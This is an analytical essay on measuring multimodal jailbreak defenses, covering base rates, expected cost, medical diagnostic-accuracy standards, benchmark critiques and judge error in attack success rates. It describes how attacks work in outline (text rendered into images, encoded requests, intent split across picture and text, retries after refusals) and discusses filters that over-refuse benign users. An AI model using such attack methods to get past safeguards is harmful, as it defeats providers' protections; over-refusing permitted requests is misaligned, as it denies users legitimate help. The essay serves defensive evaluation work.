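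An attacker whose jailbreak fails can also reword the request or redraw the picture and try again. If B had an independent 80% chance of catching each attempt, an attacker with ten attempts would get at least one past it 89% of the time. Even A would let at least one through 40% of the time. These figures would be lower if the attempts were similar and higher if the attacker learned from each block. Retries also add attacks to the traffic, so a filter's precision can rise while it protects less well.

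Providers can make retrying expensive. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for some requests that its safety classifiers block before the model has written anything. It does this for biology, attempts to copy a model's abilities, and the development of advanced language models, the categories where its false-positive rates were lowest as of September 2026. This limit makes sense because a false positive harms users more when they also have to pay for the refusal.

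Attacks are also concentrated in a few accounts. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) collected about a million conversations by offering free access to ChatGPT models to people who agreed to share their chats. Of its more than 200,000 users, at most 1,297 sent any of seven well-known jailbreak prompts, and they sent them 9,845 times in total. For one prompt, "Narotica", 211 users accounted for 3,903 uses.

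This concentration helps a provider that looks at accounts rather than single inputs. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to an attacker who sends ten attacks, and every other account sends ten harmless inputs. The provider flags an account if B blocks at least three of the ten. If B's errors are independent and its false-alarm rate is 2%, the provider would flag nearly every attacker but only 0.09% of innocent accounts. About 54% of the flags would be right, compared with 3.8% of the individual blocks.

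Assuming independence is optimistic here, because a nurse or a security researcher may ask suspicious-looking questions every day. Axelsson had a related worry about his own calculation, and wrote that more study was needed on how much data a detector should examine before deciding. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* uses policies based on waiting times as a similar compromise between acting on every alarm and ignoring them all.

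### How common attacks are in real traffic

Piet, Chow and colleagues, who study text jailbreak detection, write that privacy restrictions make it infeasible to test detectors directly on model providers' traffic. Public estimates of the base rate therefore come mostly from research chatbots, and they vary with the definition of harm.

*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) sampled 10,166 first messages to a public demo of the open chatbot Vicuna in spring 2023. Four researchers labeled the messages, using a moderation tool to screen out those that were very unlikely to be toxic. They labeled 7.10% of the messages as toxic, using a definition from research on offensive language. They labeled 1.75% as jailbreaking, meaning that the user was trying to trick the chatbot into toxic output with text that included something seemingly harmless. Visitors to a new demo may well have been more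 inclined to test its limits than ordinary users are.

Zhao and colleagues used two automatic classifiers instead of human labels. At least one classifier flagged 10.46% of user messages, and both flagged 3.73%. These are alarm rates, so they include the classifiers' mistakes, although manual checks suggested that most messages flagged by only one classifier were toxic. Of the user messages that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged, 88.5% were sexual, so the base rate for a filter against weapons instructions would be far below 10%.

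In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) counted only the universal jailbreaks in the WildChat data. These are reusable texts that can unlock many different harmful requests. They generated an answer to each prompt with the open model Mistral, then read the roughly 1,200 prompts whose answers a moderation tool had flagged. They found 54 jailbreaks among about 19,700 prompts, or 0.27%. The true share is probably higher, since this search misses any jailbreak that didn't work on Mistral.

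*ShareChat* (2025) covers newer conversations and reports average toxicity scores for five chatbots, ranging from 0.009 for Perplexity to 0.041 for Claude. An average score is not the share of messages that are harmful, but the spread is a reason not to use one platform's base rate for another.

Providers do not appear to publish what share of their traffic is jailbreak attempts. The nearest figures concern users in distress. OpenAI estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. It adds that even a highly accurate test for a condition this rare may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The estimate shows how rare a serious category of message can be on a mass-market service, although these messages are not attacks.

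The precision of A and B at these rates would be:

| What the filter should catch | Share of inputs | Precision of A | Precision of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any toxic message (Lin and colleagues) | 7.10% | 19% | 75% |
| Jailbreaking messages (Lin and colleagues) | 1.75% | 5% | 42% |
| Universal jailbreaks (Piet and colleagues) | 0.27% | 0.9% | 10% |
| Signs of suicidal thoughts (OpenAI) | 0.05% | 0.2% | 2% |

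ChatGPT handled about 18 billion messages a week, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs of Mental Health Challenges*. At that volume, B would wrongly block about 360 million messages a week, and even a false-alarm rate of 0.08% would mean about 14 million wrong blocks.

All of these estimates come from text. Attacks could be rarer or more common among uploaded images, audio and video than in text, so an evaluation of a multimodal defense should report precision at a range of base rates, perhaps from one in 100 to one in 10,000.

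### Expected cost

Whether A or B is the better choice depends on Provost and Fawcett's expected cost, which weights each error by how often it happens and how much harm it does. Precision is not enough to choose between them, because a missed attack and a refused user are not equally bad.

At one attack per 1,000 inputs, A catches 150 more attacks than B in every million inputs and wrongly blocks 279,720 more harmless ones. A is therefore the better choice only if missing one attack is worse than wrongly blocking about 1,865 harmless inputs (279,720 / 150). On a test set where half the inputs are attacks, that threshold falls to about 1.9 harmless inputs.

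The same comparison works for the two trivial options of blocking nothing and blocking everything. At one attack per 1,000, blocking nothing is best if a miss is less than about 25 times as bad as a false alarm. B is best from there up to 1,865 times, A from 1,865 to about 14,000, and blocking everything beyond that.

For a filter with an adjustable threshold, the expected cost also determines the best setting. Lowering the threshold slightly catches more attacks but adds false alarms, which is worthwhile as long as the harm prevented exceeds the harm from the added false alarms. The best point on a smooth ROC curve is therefore where its slope equals the number of benign inputs per attack divided by the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. This is also the slope of the lines of equal expected cost.

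When attacks are rare, the best operating point is on the steep part of the ROC curve, near the left edge, where false alarms are few. It moves right as a missed attack becomes more harmful relative to a false alarm. If B's scores follow the equal-variance Gaussian model, its curve has a slope of about 5.8 at its current operating point. With one attack per 1,000 inputs, that point is best if a miss is about 173 times as bad as a false alarm.

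The two costs are averages, and both depend on what happens after the filter's decision. If the model itself refuses nine out of ten attacks that get past the filter, the average cost of a miss falls to about a tenth. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) points out that a false alarm can interrupt work, reduce trust in the safeguard and add operating costs. A false alarm does less damage if another model answers instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's classifiers sent some flagged prompts for its model Claude Fable 5 to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and refused others. Even so, several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5, and counting annoyed users would not capture that harm.

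### Net benefit and decision curves

Medical researchers do a version of this calculation without money. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers and Elkin, 2006) starts from the probability of disease at which a patient would choose treatment. This threshold probability shows how the patient weighs the two errors. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do up to ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer. The doctor's threshold is 10%, which means the doctor considers missing a cancer nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy.

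According to *Decision curve analysis revisited*, treating a person with probability p of disease is worthwhile if p times the gain from treating a sick person exceeds (1 − p) times the loss from treating a healthy one. The break-even value of p is loss / (loss + gain). By the same rule, a provider that considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm should block any input with more than a 1% chance of being an attack.

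A guard's score often differs from the probability that an input is an attack in deployment. For example, a guard that gives accurate probabilities on a test set where half the inputs are attacks may give an input a 90% chance of being an attack, or odds of nine to one. If one in 1,000 inputs is an attack in deployment, the same evidence implies a chance of about 0.9%, so this provider should let the input through.

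Net benefit puts both errors on one scale:

net benefit = base rate × detection rate − (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate × w,

where w is the odds at the threshold probability, or one divided by the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. The unit is caught attacks per input. Ranking by net benefit gives the same order as ranking by expected cost. At one attack per 1,000, the net benefit per million inputs would be:

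| A miss is as bad as | Defense A | Defense B | Block everything | Block nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 false alarms | −29,020 | −1,198 | −98,900 | 0 |
| 100 false alarms | −2,047 | 600 | −8,990 | 0 |
| 1,000 false alarms | 650 | 780 | 1 | 0 |
| 5,000 false alarms | 890 | 796 | 800 | 0 |
| 20,000 false alarms | 935 | 799 | 950 | 0 |

In the second row, B is worth as much as a filter that catches 600 attacks with no false alarms, while A is worse than having no filter. A decision curve plots these values against the threshold probability, with one line for each option. Deployers who weigh the two errors differently can use it to see whether their disagreement changes the choice. Vickers and colleagues recommend a test if it has the highest net benefit across the whole range of reasonable preferences. They also describe subtracting a "test harm" for the burden of the test itself, which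 for a jailbreak filter could be the delay it adds to every answer.

Waibl and colleagues decline to combine their measurements into one score because the right trade-off depends on the deployment. A decision curve addresses that objection better than a fixed composite score because it lets readers choose the weights. But each curve assumes a base rate, so a benchmark would have to print several curves for different base rates.

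### Can catastrophic misuse be priced?

Nearly all missed jailbreaks do little damage, but a very small number could contribute to a disaster, and the average cost of a miss may depend almost entirely on those few. Suppose one input in 1,000 is an attack, a false alarm costs ten cents, the disaster costs $10 billion, and smaller harms are ignored. If one missed attack in a million leads to the disaster, the average miss costs $10,000, as much as 100,000 false alarms, and the cheapest policy is to refuse everything. The cheapest policy is A if the probability is one in ten million, and B if it is one in 100 million. No test of a filter can distinguish between these probabilities, so any estimate of the expected cost depends on a guess.

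However, Vickers and colleagues note that nobody can use a prediction to make a decision without some threshold probability, and the same is true of a guard's score. A provider that sets a threshold has judged how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, even if it never wrote that judgment down. Some researchers also think misuse risk can be estimated quantitatively. Waibl and colleagues cite work by Clymer and colleagues (2025) on how a developer can do this using attacks by its own testers.

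The usual alternative is to limit the rate of one error and minimize the other. In their text-only tests, Tehabsim and colleagues limited the false-alarm rate to 1% and 5%. For the 1% limit, they set the threshold at the score that only 1% of a set of benign prompts exceeded. This method requires no base rate or estimate of harm, and different laboratories can apply it in the same way.

But a false-alarm budget also implies a judgment about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. On B's Gaussian curve, with one attack per 1,000 inputs, a 1% budget is the best choice only if a miss is about 78 times as bad as a false alarm. For a 0.1% budget, the ratio is only about 9. That lower ratio may be reasonable for sexual stories, which made up much of the flagged traffic in WildChat, but it is hard to defend for help with a biological weapon. A single budget for all kinds of harm therefore seems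 a mistake.

For the gravest categories, a provider can set a minimum detection rate instead of a limit on false alarms, and accept the false alarms that result. Anthropic made a choice of this kind with Fable 5. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company explains that it started with a very broad biology classifier so that it could release the model while it worked on a more precise one. Delaying general access instead would have denied the model to everyone, including the biologists whose harmless questions the broad classifier blocked.

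## What multimodal benchmarks report, checked against diagnostic-accuracy standards

To calculate a filter's precision or expected cost, you need both its detection rate and its false-alarm rate, measured on inputs that resemble real use. Medical researchers have checklists for whether a study of a diagnostic test provides these. Most multimodal jailbreak benchmarks would fail such a checklist because they contain no benign inputs, so they can't be used to measure a false-alarm rate.

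### How medicine judges a test

In a diagnostic-accuracy study, researchers give a group of people the test under evaluation, called the index test. They compare its results with a reference standard, the best available method of finding out who has the disease. When researchers evaluate a jailbreak defense this way, the defense is the index test, the inputs take the place of the people, and an input that is an attack corresponds to a person who has the disease.

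STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy) is a list of what to report in a study of diagnostic accuracy. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) is the current version and has 30 items. Authors should give the threshold for a positive result, say whether they fixed it in advance, and explain how they handled unclear results. They should describe which other conditions the people without the disease had, and print the full table of test results against the reference standard, with confidence intervals for the accuracy figures. These details matter because a test's sensitivity and specificity vary with how patients present and which tests they have already had.

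Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, extended the list to medical tests that use AI, after a process involving more than 240 people. The list now has 40 items, and *AUDIT-AI* counts 14 of them as new and four as revised. Two of the additions in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* would be useful for jailbreak defenses. One is to report whether the distribution of the disease in the data matches what one would expect among the intended users. The other is to report whether the test's outputs are available for audit, which for a defense would mean releasing its verdict on every input.

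Reviewers use a different tool, QUADAS, to judge whether a study's design could have distorted its results. QUADAS-2 covers patient selection, the index test, the reference standard, and the flow and timing of patients through the study. Its questions, reprinted in *Diagnostic accuracy of skin-prick testing for allergic rhinitis*, include whether the researchers set the threshold in advance and whether every patient received the same reference standard. Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues published its successor, *QUADAS-3*, in February 2026, and the University of Bristol now recommends it. Reviewers using QUADAS-3 first describe the ideal trial for their question, then judge each accuracy estimate separately instead of giving the whole study one verdict.

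None of the benchmarks below runs the ideal trial of a jailbreak filter, which would take a consecutive sample of real inputs, run the filter at a threshold fixed beforehand, and have experts check every input, including those the filter let through.

Medical researchers also often fall short of their own reporting standards. Bossuyt and colleagues report that studies included an average of only 1.4 more items after the first STARD list appeared in 2003. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* found that 74 studies of bedside ultrasound reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items.

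### Four sources of error

**Spectrum bias** occurs when a study includes only part of the range of people who will take the test in practice. A common cause is the case-control design, in which researchers recruit known patients and healthy people separately. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, explain that the patients tend to be the sickest and the controls the healthiest, which inflates both sensitivity and specificity. They cite a review of 184 studies in which case-control designs overstated diagnostic performance threefold. A comparable measure for a defense is the odds that it blocks an attack divided by the odds that it blocks a benign input. For defense B (80% detection, 2% false alarms), this ratio is 196. If an easy test had tripled that ratio, B's true detection rate would be 57% at the same false-alarm rate.

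Most tests of jailbreak detectors are case-control studies, with attacks from one dataset and benign inputs from another. Suppose the attacks are FigStep's pictures of text and the benign inputs are holiday photographs. A filter that blocks every picture of text would score perfectly, but in use it would also block receipts, lecture slides and screenshots.

A test with only borderline benign inputs, such as a chemistry teacher's question about a hazard label, instead overstates the false-alarm rate. Suppose a filter blocks 0.5% of ordinary benign inputs and 30% of borderline ones, and 2% of benign inputs in deployment are borderline. Its overall false-alarm rate is then about 1.1%, which a test on ordinary inputs alone would understate by about half and a test on borderline inputs alone would overstate 27-fold. A good evaluation therefore includes both kinds and reports a separate rate for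 each, so that deployers can weight the rates by their own traffic.

Detection and false-alarm rates don't depend mathematically on the base rate, but they can shift with it in practice because the spectrum, or mix of cases, can change too. According to Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, a test developed where a disease is common typically has lower sensitivity and higher specificity where the disease is rarer. A filter developed on blatant attacks and borderline questions could likewise miss more attacks but raise fewer false alarms in ordinary traffic.

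**Partial verification** means that only some study participants receive the reference standard. If doctors give it only to those who tested positive, they never find the patients the test missed. Pavlou and colleagues note that this makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low.

An operator who reviews only blocked inputs makes the same mistake. If B screens a million inputs, of which 1,000 are attacks, the review covers 800 caught attacks and 19,980 false alarms. Every attack and every harmless input in the review was blocked, so the detection and false-alarm rates both appear to be 100%. The operator can correct this by also reviewing a random sample of the passed inputs and scaling up the counts. In a 1% sample, each missed attack would represent 100, but the sample would contain only about two of the 200 missed attacks, so a reliable estimate would require a larger sample.

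**Choosing the threshold after seeing the results** makes a detector look better than it is, especially in a small study, because developers can pick the cutoff that best suits their data. If a developer tests 100 benign inputs and sets the threshold just above the highest score, the measured false-alarm rate is 0%, but the detector would on average block about 1% of new benign inputs of the same kind. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, that means roughly ten false alarms for every attack. Developers can avoid this problem by setting the threshold on one set of inputs and measuring the detection and false-alarm rates on another.

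**Indeterminate results** are neither clearly positive nor clearly negative, such as an unreadable scan. Leaving them out removes hard cases. Pavlou and colleagues recommend counting them as errors, so that an unreadable scan is a miss if the patient has the disease and a false alarm if not. In a meta-analysis of heart scans that they cite, this method gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.93, while more lenient methods gave 0.96 to 0.99.

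A guard model that returns neither "safe" nor "unsafe" also produces an indeterminate result. A deployed system will still either pass or block the input, and the evaluator should count that outcome. A model that misreads a picture is a harder case. *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports both the ordinary ASR and a conditional ASR that excludes inputs the model misunderstood.

Reporting both ASR and conditional ASR is useful for defenses that alter images. Suppose 40 of 100 attacks succeed on an undefended model that reads every picture. A defense then blurs the pictures so that the model misreads 60 of them, and 16 of the other 40 attacks succeed. The ASR falls from 40% to 16%, but the conditional ASR is still 40% (16 of 40). The defense works only by making pictures unreadable, and it would probably make a harmless user's photograph of a timetable unreadable too.

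### What the benchmarks report

Jia and colleagues compare five earlier benchmarks with their own, OmniSafeBench-MM:

| Benchmark | Attack methods | Defenses | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 2 | 3 | ASR, perplexity |
| MM-SafetyBench | 1 | 1 | ASR, refusal rate |
| JailBreakV-28K | 5 | 0 | ASR |
| HADES | 1 | 0 | ASR |
| MMJ-Bench | 6 | 4 | ASR, detection rate, score on ordinary tasks |
| OmniSafeBench-MM | 13 | 15 | Harmfulness, alignment and detail, combined into ASR |

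The MMJ-Bench row matches the original paper. For FigStep, Jia and colleagues list five target models, but the published FigStep paper reports an average over six.

The table contains no false-alarm rates. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model, which is unrelated to false alarms. A refusal rate on benign requests could serve as a false-alarm rate, but MM-SafetyBench contains only unsafe requests, so every refusal there is correct. Of the six, only MMJ-Bench has a score for ordinary tasks.

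Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-UBench*, a benchmark for guard models, list the share of unsafe items in several datasets:

| Dataset | Inputs besides text | Unsafe items |
|---|---|---|
| VLGuard | Images | 43% |
| Omni-UBench | Images, audio, video | 78% |
| MM-SafetyBench | Images | 100% |
| AJailBench | Audio | 100% |
| Video-SafetyBench | Video | 100% |
| Omni-SafetyBench | Images, audio, video | 100% |

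In a dataset with only unsafe items, a filter that blocks everything has perfect accuracy, precision and recall. Wang, Chen and colleagues added questions from general-purpose benchmarks because tests on the existing multimodal safety datasets alone would not reveal interference with normal inputs. They also paired harmless pictures with wording typical of jailbreaks, which makes the benign items harder to classify.

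An overall score on a mix of attacks can also be misleading. JailBreakV-28K has 20,000 text-based jailbreak prompts and 8,000 image-based ones, all derived from 2,000 malicious queries, according to *JailbreakZoo* (2024). A text-only filter that catches 95% of the text-based attacks and none of the image-based ones would score 68% overall, which looks like the result of a mediocre multimodal filter. Reporting a separate score for each kind of attack would show that the filter misses every image-based one.

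Researchers who evaluate text-only guards have been quicker to measure false alarms. Wang and colleagues' survey *SoK* criticizes evaluations for often overlooking benign prompts that guards misclassify, and it uses the false positive rate as a core measure. Some recent multimodal benchmarks still omit false positives. MMJailBench (August 2026) combines 272 harmful intents with six phrasings, five kinds of picture and two ways of delivering the instruction, for a total of 16,320 inputs, all harmful. ASR on the full set ranged from 2.17% for GPT-5 to 78.38% for GLM-4.6V. The design works well for finding which features of an attack weaken refusals, but GPT-5's low score could partly reflect a tendency to refuse harmless requests too.

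### OmniSafeBench-MM

OmniSafeBench-MM, from December 2025, is the broadest of the six benchmarks. Jia and colleagues built it by having GPT-4o write risky requests in 50 categories, phrased as questions, commands or statements, and having an image generator make a picture for each. They list 13 attacks, 15 defenses and 18 models, but tested only some of the combinations. They tested 16 models against the eight attacks that need no access to a model's internals, and MiniGPT-4 against the five that need it. Their main defense tables cover four attacks, with 13 defenses tested on GPT-4o and two on LLaVA-1.5.

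Each answer receives three scores. Harmfulness, from 1 to 10, is how severe the consequences of the act would be. Alignment, from 1 to 5, is how fully the answer does what the user asked. Detail, also from 1 to 5, is how much of the necessary information the answer contains. A jailbreak succeeds if all three scores are at least 3.

Jia and colleagues define this rule clearly, as STARD recommends for a reference standard, and it excludes vague answers that a looser rule might count as successes. But it discards most of the information about severity. An answer with a harmfulness score of 3 counts as much as one with a 10, and one with a harmfulness score of 10 but a detail score of 2 doesn't count at all. A low ASR can also mean that the model wasn't capable enough to give details. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for MiniGPT-4, where the ImgJP attack had an ASR of 15.4% and an average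 detail score of 1.93.

The separate scores can show differences that ASR doesn't. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the same ASR against FigStep and similarly low harmfulness, but GPT-5's average detail score was 3.70 and Claude's was 1.50. GPT-5 may have written long, safe answers where Claude refused briefly. If so, users with legitimate questions might find GPT-5 more helpful, but confirming this would require a test with such questions.

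Jia and colleagues say that their scores allow a "safety-utility" analysis, and that some defenses reduce harmfulness but also make the model less helpful. However, they describe no benign inputs. Their alignment score measures how well the model fulfills a harmful request, so a defense should usually lower it. A defense could block every benign image without changing any of the three scores. Their main defense tables include only ASR, not these scores.

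The defense results do show how much a filter's performance depends on the attack. The relative fall in ASR on GPT-4o gives each filter's detection rate among the attacks that would have succeeded:

| Filter | CS-DJ | FigStep | MML | HIMRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailGuard | 86% | 6% | 1% | 22% |
| CIDER | 86% | 5% | 2% | 21% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 6% | 3% | 2% | 90% |
| QGuard | 19% | 73% | 99.8% | 91% |

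CS-DJ distracts the model with altered images, MML encodes the request and has the model decode it, and HIMRD splits the harmful intent between picture and text. An average over the four attacks would depend mainly on which attacks the researchers chose. QGuard, which checks inputs with a set of questions, stopped nearly every successful MML attack. It may have recognized the harmful requests, or it may block anything that looks like a decoding puzzle, including harmless ones. Testing QGuard on a few hundred harmless puzzles in the same format would show which explanation is right.

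The defense tables give percentages without the counts or confidence intervals that STARD requires, so small differences are hard to interpret. Jia and colleagues write that retraining with VLGuard raised the ASR of MML on LLaVA-1.5 from 0.93% to 1.73%, but their table shows a rise from 0.67% to 1.13%. The percentages fit a test of 1,500 prompts, in which case the rise was either 12 extra harmful answers or seven. Jia and colleagues suggest that retraining may create new weaknesses, but so few answers are weak evidence for that. CS-DJ had an ASR of 0% on the undefended model, so no defense could lower it.

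### MMJ-Bench

*MMJ-Bench* (Weng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used 200 harmful requests and six open models. It measured the detection rate on attacks and tested utility with MM-Vet, a set of ordinary questions about images on which GPT-4 grades each answer from 0 to 1. MM-Vet scores fall when a defense makes the model refuse more of these questions or answer them less well. A false-alarm rate would miss the worse answers, but a lower MM-Vet score doesn't show which change caused it.

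JailGuard allows a rough separation of the two, because in their setup it either refused an input or passed it to the model unchanged. If a refusal scores zero and JailGuard blocks easy and hard questions equally often, the relative loss in the MM-Vet score is its false-alarm rate. The table compares this estimate with the average detection rate over eight attack settings:

| Model | Detection rate | MM-Vet score before and after | Estimated false-alarm rate |
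|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 63% | 0.305, 0.298 | 2% |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 36% | 0.306, 0.285 | 7% |
| InstructBlip | 49% | 0.261, 0.179 | 31% |
| Qwen-VL | 79% | 0.492, 0.246 | 50% |
| MiniGPT4-13b | 51% | 0.197, 0.049 | 75% |
| MiniGPT4-7b | 66% | 0.227, 0.044 | 81% |

On both versions of MiniGPT4, JailGuard apparently blocked ordinary questions more often than attacks, which is worse than random guessing. Its detection rate was highest on Qwen-VL, but it also seems to have blocked half of the ordinary questions there. It was a much better detector on LLaVA-v1.6, where its detection rate was only the third highest.

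These estimates are rough and may be too low. JailGuard checks for diverging answers, which are probably most common on questions the model would have got wrong anyway, and blocking those questions doesn't lower the score. Weng and colleagues conclude from the falling scores that JailGuard and CIDER may misclassify many clean inputs. The detectors' verdicts on the MM-Vet questions would show exactly how many they misclassify.

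JailGuard's detection rate also sometimes overstates its protection. On MiniGPT4-13b, it flagged half of the ADV-64 attacks, which add visible noise to an image, but the attack success rate fell only from 44% to 43%. Nearly all the attacks it flagged must have been ones that would have failed anyway. Weng and colleagues used the version of JailGuard that rotates images because it had the highest detection rate in the original paper. Choosing a version from earlier data avoids tuning on the test data, but choosing by detection rate ignores false alarms.

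AdaShield's evaluation covers only attacks that put harmful content into a picture, and CIDER's covers only attacks that add optimized noise, because each defense was designed for that type. This is reasonable for checking whether a defense works as intended, but it tests a narrow spectrum of attacks. CIDER reduced the attack success rate to zero for three of the four attacks on LLaVA-v1.5, while the model's MM-Vet score fell from 0.306 to 0.191. That drop is equivalent to a false-alarm rate of about 38%.

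Weng and colleagues describe the effect of AdaShield-A, an optimized safety prompt, on utility as minimal to positive. That holds for the average score across the six models, which went from 0.298 to 0.295. But the score roughly halved on LLaVA-v1.5, from 0.306 to 0.152, and rose on LLaVA-v1.6, from 0.305 to 0.372, so someone deploying one model needs the figure for that model.

Weng and colleagues also warn that a low ASR may reflect a model's poor visual understanding. InstructBlip often resisted FigStep only because it repeated the text in the image instead of following it. The measured ASR also depended on the judge. FigStep's average ASR was 51.7% when GPT-4 judged the responses and 25.1% when a specialized classifier did.

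### Where the medical analogy fails

A study could satisfy every item on the STARD list and still report a detection rate that falls sharply once attackers have studied the filter. Some pathogens evolve in ways that defeat a diagnostic test, but they don't do so on purpose, whereas someone attacking a chatbot sees each refusal within seconds and can change the next picture accordingly. MMJ-Bench generates its attacks before applying the defenses, so its detection rates describe attackers who don't know about the defense.

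False-alarm rates are more likely than detection rates to stay accurate over time, because people with harmless questions have little reason to study a filter. Diagnostic-accuracy methods from medicine therefore need little change to measure false alarms. To measure detection, evaluators also need attackers who know the defense and are trying to beat it, and they should report how many attempts each attacker had.

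Whether an input is an attack also depends on the model, whereas a patient's disease doesn't depend on the scanner. The same FigStep picture can jailbreak LLaVA-v1.5 but fail harmlessly on MiniGPT4, which misread the task as a request to generate an image. If a "positive" is an attack that works, evaluators need a new reference standard for each model.

Each intent in MMJailBench appears in 60 versions, and a filter that recognizes one version will probably recognize many of the others. Confidence intervals would be too narrow if they treated all 16,320 inputs as independent, like separate patients in a diagnostic-accuracy study.

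The medical preference for consecutive samples is also hard to satisfy. At one attack per 1,000 inputs, experts would have to check a million inputs to find 1,000 attacks. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues, in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers* (2016), used a case-control design to evaluate hearing screening for children starting school because hearing loss was so rare. A provider can compromise by collecting attacks separately and taking the other inputs from consecutive real traffic. Those inputs need little labeling, because with so few attacks the share of traffic that a filter blocks is close to its false-alarm rate. For B, the blocked share would be 2.08%, compared with a false-alarm rate of 2%.

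## Errors in judging whether an attack succeeded

Every ASR depends on a judge, the rule, model or person that decides whether an answer was harmful. In MMJ-Bench, changing only the judge halved FigStep's average ASR. A judge is also a detector, but of harmful answers instead of attacks. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful answers it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless answers it flags. Nearly all the research on these errors uses text-only models. The formulas also hold for multimodal models, but the error rates may be different.

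### What an ASR estimates

Researchers usually compare ASRs to find out which model is safer or which attack is stronger. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that the evidence often doesn't support such conclusions. They treat an ASR as an estimate of a probability, much as the survival rate in a clinical trial estimates the rate for a wider group of patients. To define that probability, a researcher has to state what counts as a harmful answer, which population of harmful requests the test represents, and what the attacker can do, including how many attempts are allowed. In the test, a list of prompts stands in for that population and a judge for the definition of harm.

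Two ASRs are comparable if they estimate the same probability and both tests measure it accurately. Chouldechova and colleagues call the first condition conceptual coherence and the second measurement validity. A trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one would lack conceptual coherence, no matter how many patients it enrolled.

A bad list of prompts makes a measurement invalid even with a perfect judge. Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods on 160 prompts that were supposed to violate AI providers' usage policies, but one of the prompts only asked for tips on using adult dating apps. A defense that refused this prompt would lower its ASR, although the refusal is a false alarm. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the list's ten prompts about political activities and judged that complying would be a clear violation for one, borderline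 for seven and clearly harmless for two.

### The judge-error formula

Suppose that a share *a* of the answers in a test are really harmful. The judge flags a fraction TPR of those and a fraction FPR of the remaining 1 − *a*, so

expected ASR = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally unsafe systems can get different scores. Both systems give harmful answers to half of the attacks, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each, but the expected ASR is 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. These figures imply a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. The judge makes more false positives and fewer misses on the second system, which leaves its accuracy unchanged but raises the ASR. Overall accuracy is therefore little help in judging whether a comparison is fair.

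In practice, changing the judge can reverse which model appears more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues cite tests by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which a jailbreak had an ASR of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge.

A researcher who knows the judge's error rates can solve the formula for the true success rate:

*a* = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

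This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for estimating prevalence with an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that act as judges. The denominator is the judge's Youden's J, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when J is small.

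Suppose a paper reports an ASR of 5% for a defended model, using a judge that flags 90% of harmful answers and 4% of harmless ones. The corrected rate is (0.05 − 0.04) / (0.90 − 0.04), or about 1.2%. In a test of 1,000 attacks, the judge would have flagged 50 answers, of which only about 10 were harmful, and missed about one other harmful answer.

The same judge would give these results at other true success rates:

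| True success rate | Expected ASR | Share of flagged answers that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| 1.2% | 5.0% | 21% |
| 5% | 8.3% | 54% |
| 28.6% | 28.6% | 90% |
| 60% | 55.6% | 97% |

Lee and colleagues show that the two kinds of error cancel out when the true rate equals FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR), which is 28.6% for this judge. Below that point the ASR is too high, and above it the ASR is too low.

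### Why strong defenses suffer most

When a defense works well, nearly every answer is harmless, and each harmless answer is a possible false positive for the judge. The same base-rate effect lowers a filter's precision in ordinary traffic. With the judge in the table, even a perfect defense would have an expected ASR of 4%. A defense that allowed harmful answers to 2.4% of attacks would score 6.1%, and one that allowed half as many would score 5.0%, so a twofold difference would look small.

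Judge errors also distort a detection rate calculated from two ASRs. If a filter lowers the true success rate from 60% to 1.2%, it stops 98% of the attacks that would have succeeded. But the ASR expected from the judge's verdicts falls from 55.6% to 5.0%, which implies a detection rate of only 91%. The difference between the two ASRs is more reliable than their ratio because the false positives largely cancel out. Dividing the difference of 50.6 points by the judge's J of 0.86 gives the true fall of 58.8 points.

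This works only if the judge has the same error rates on defended and undefended answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that reusing one set of human labels for several models requires the same assumption. The assumption is risky when a defense changes how the model writes, for example by making it hedge or describe the image before answering.

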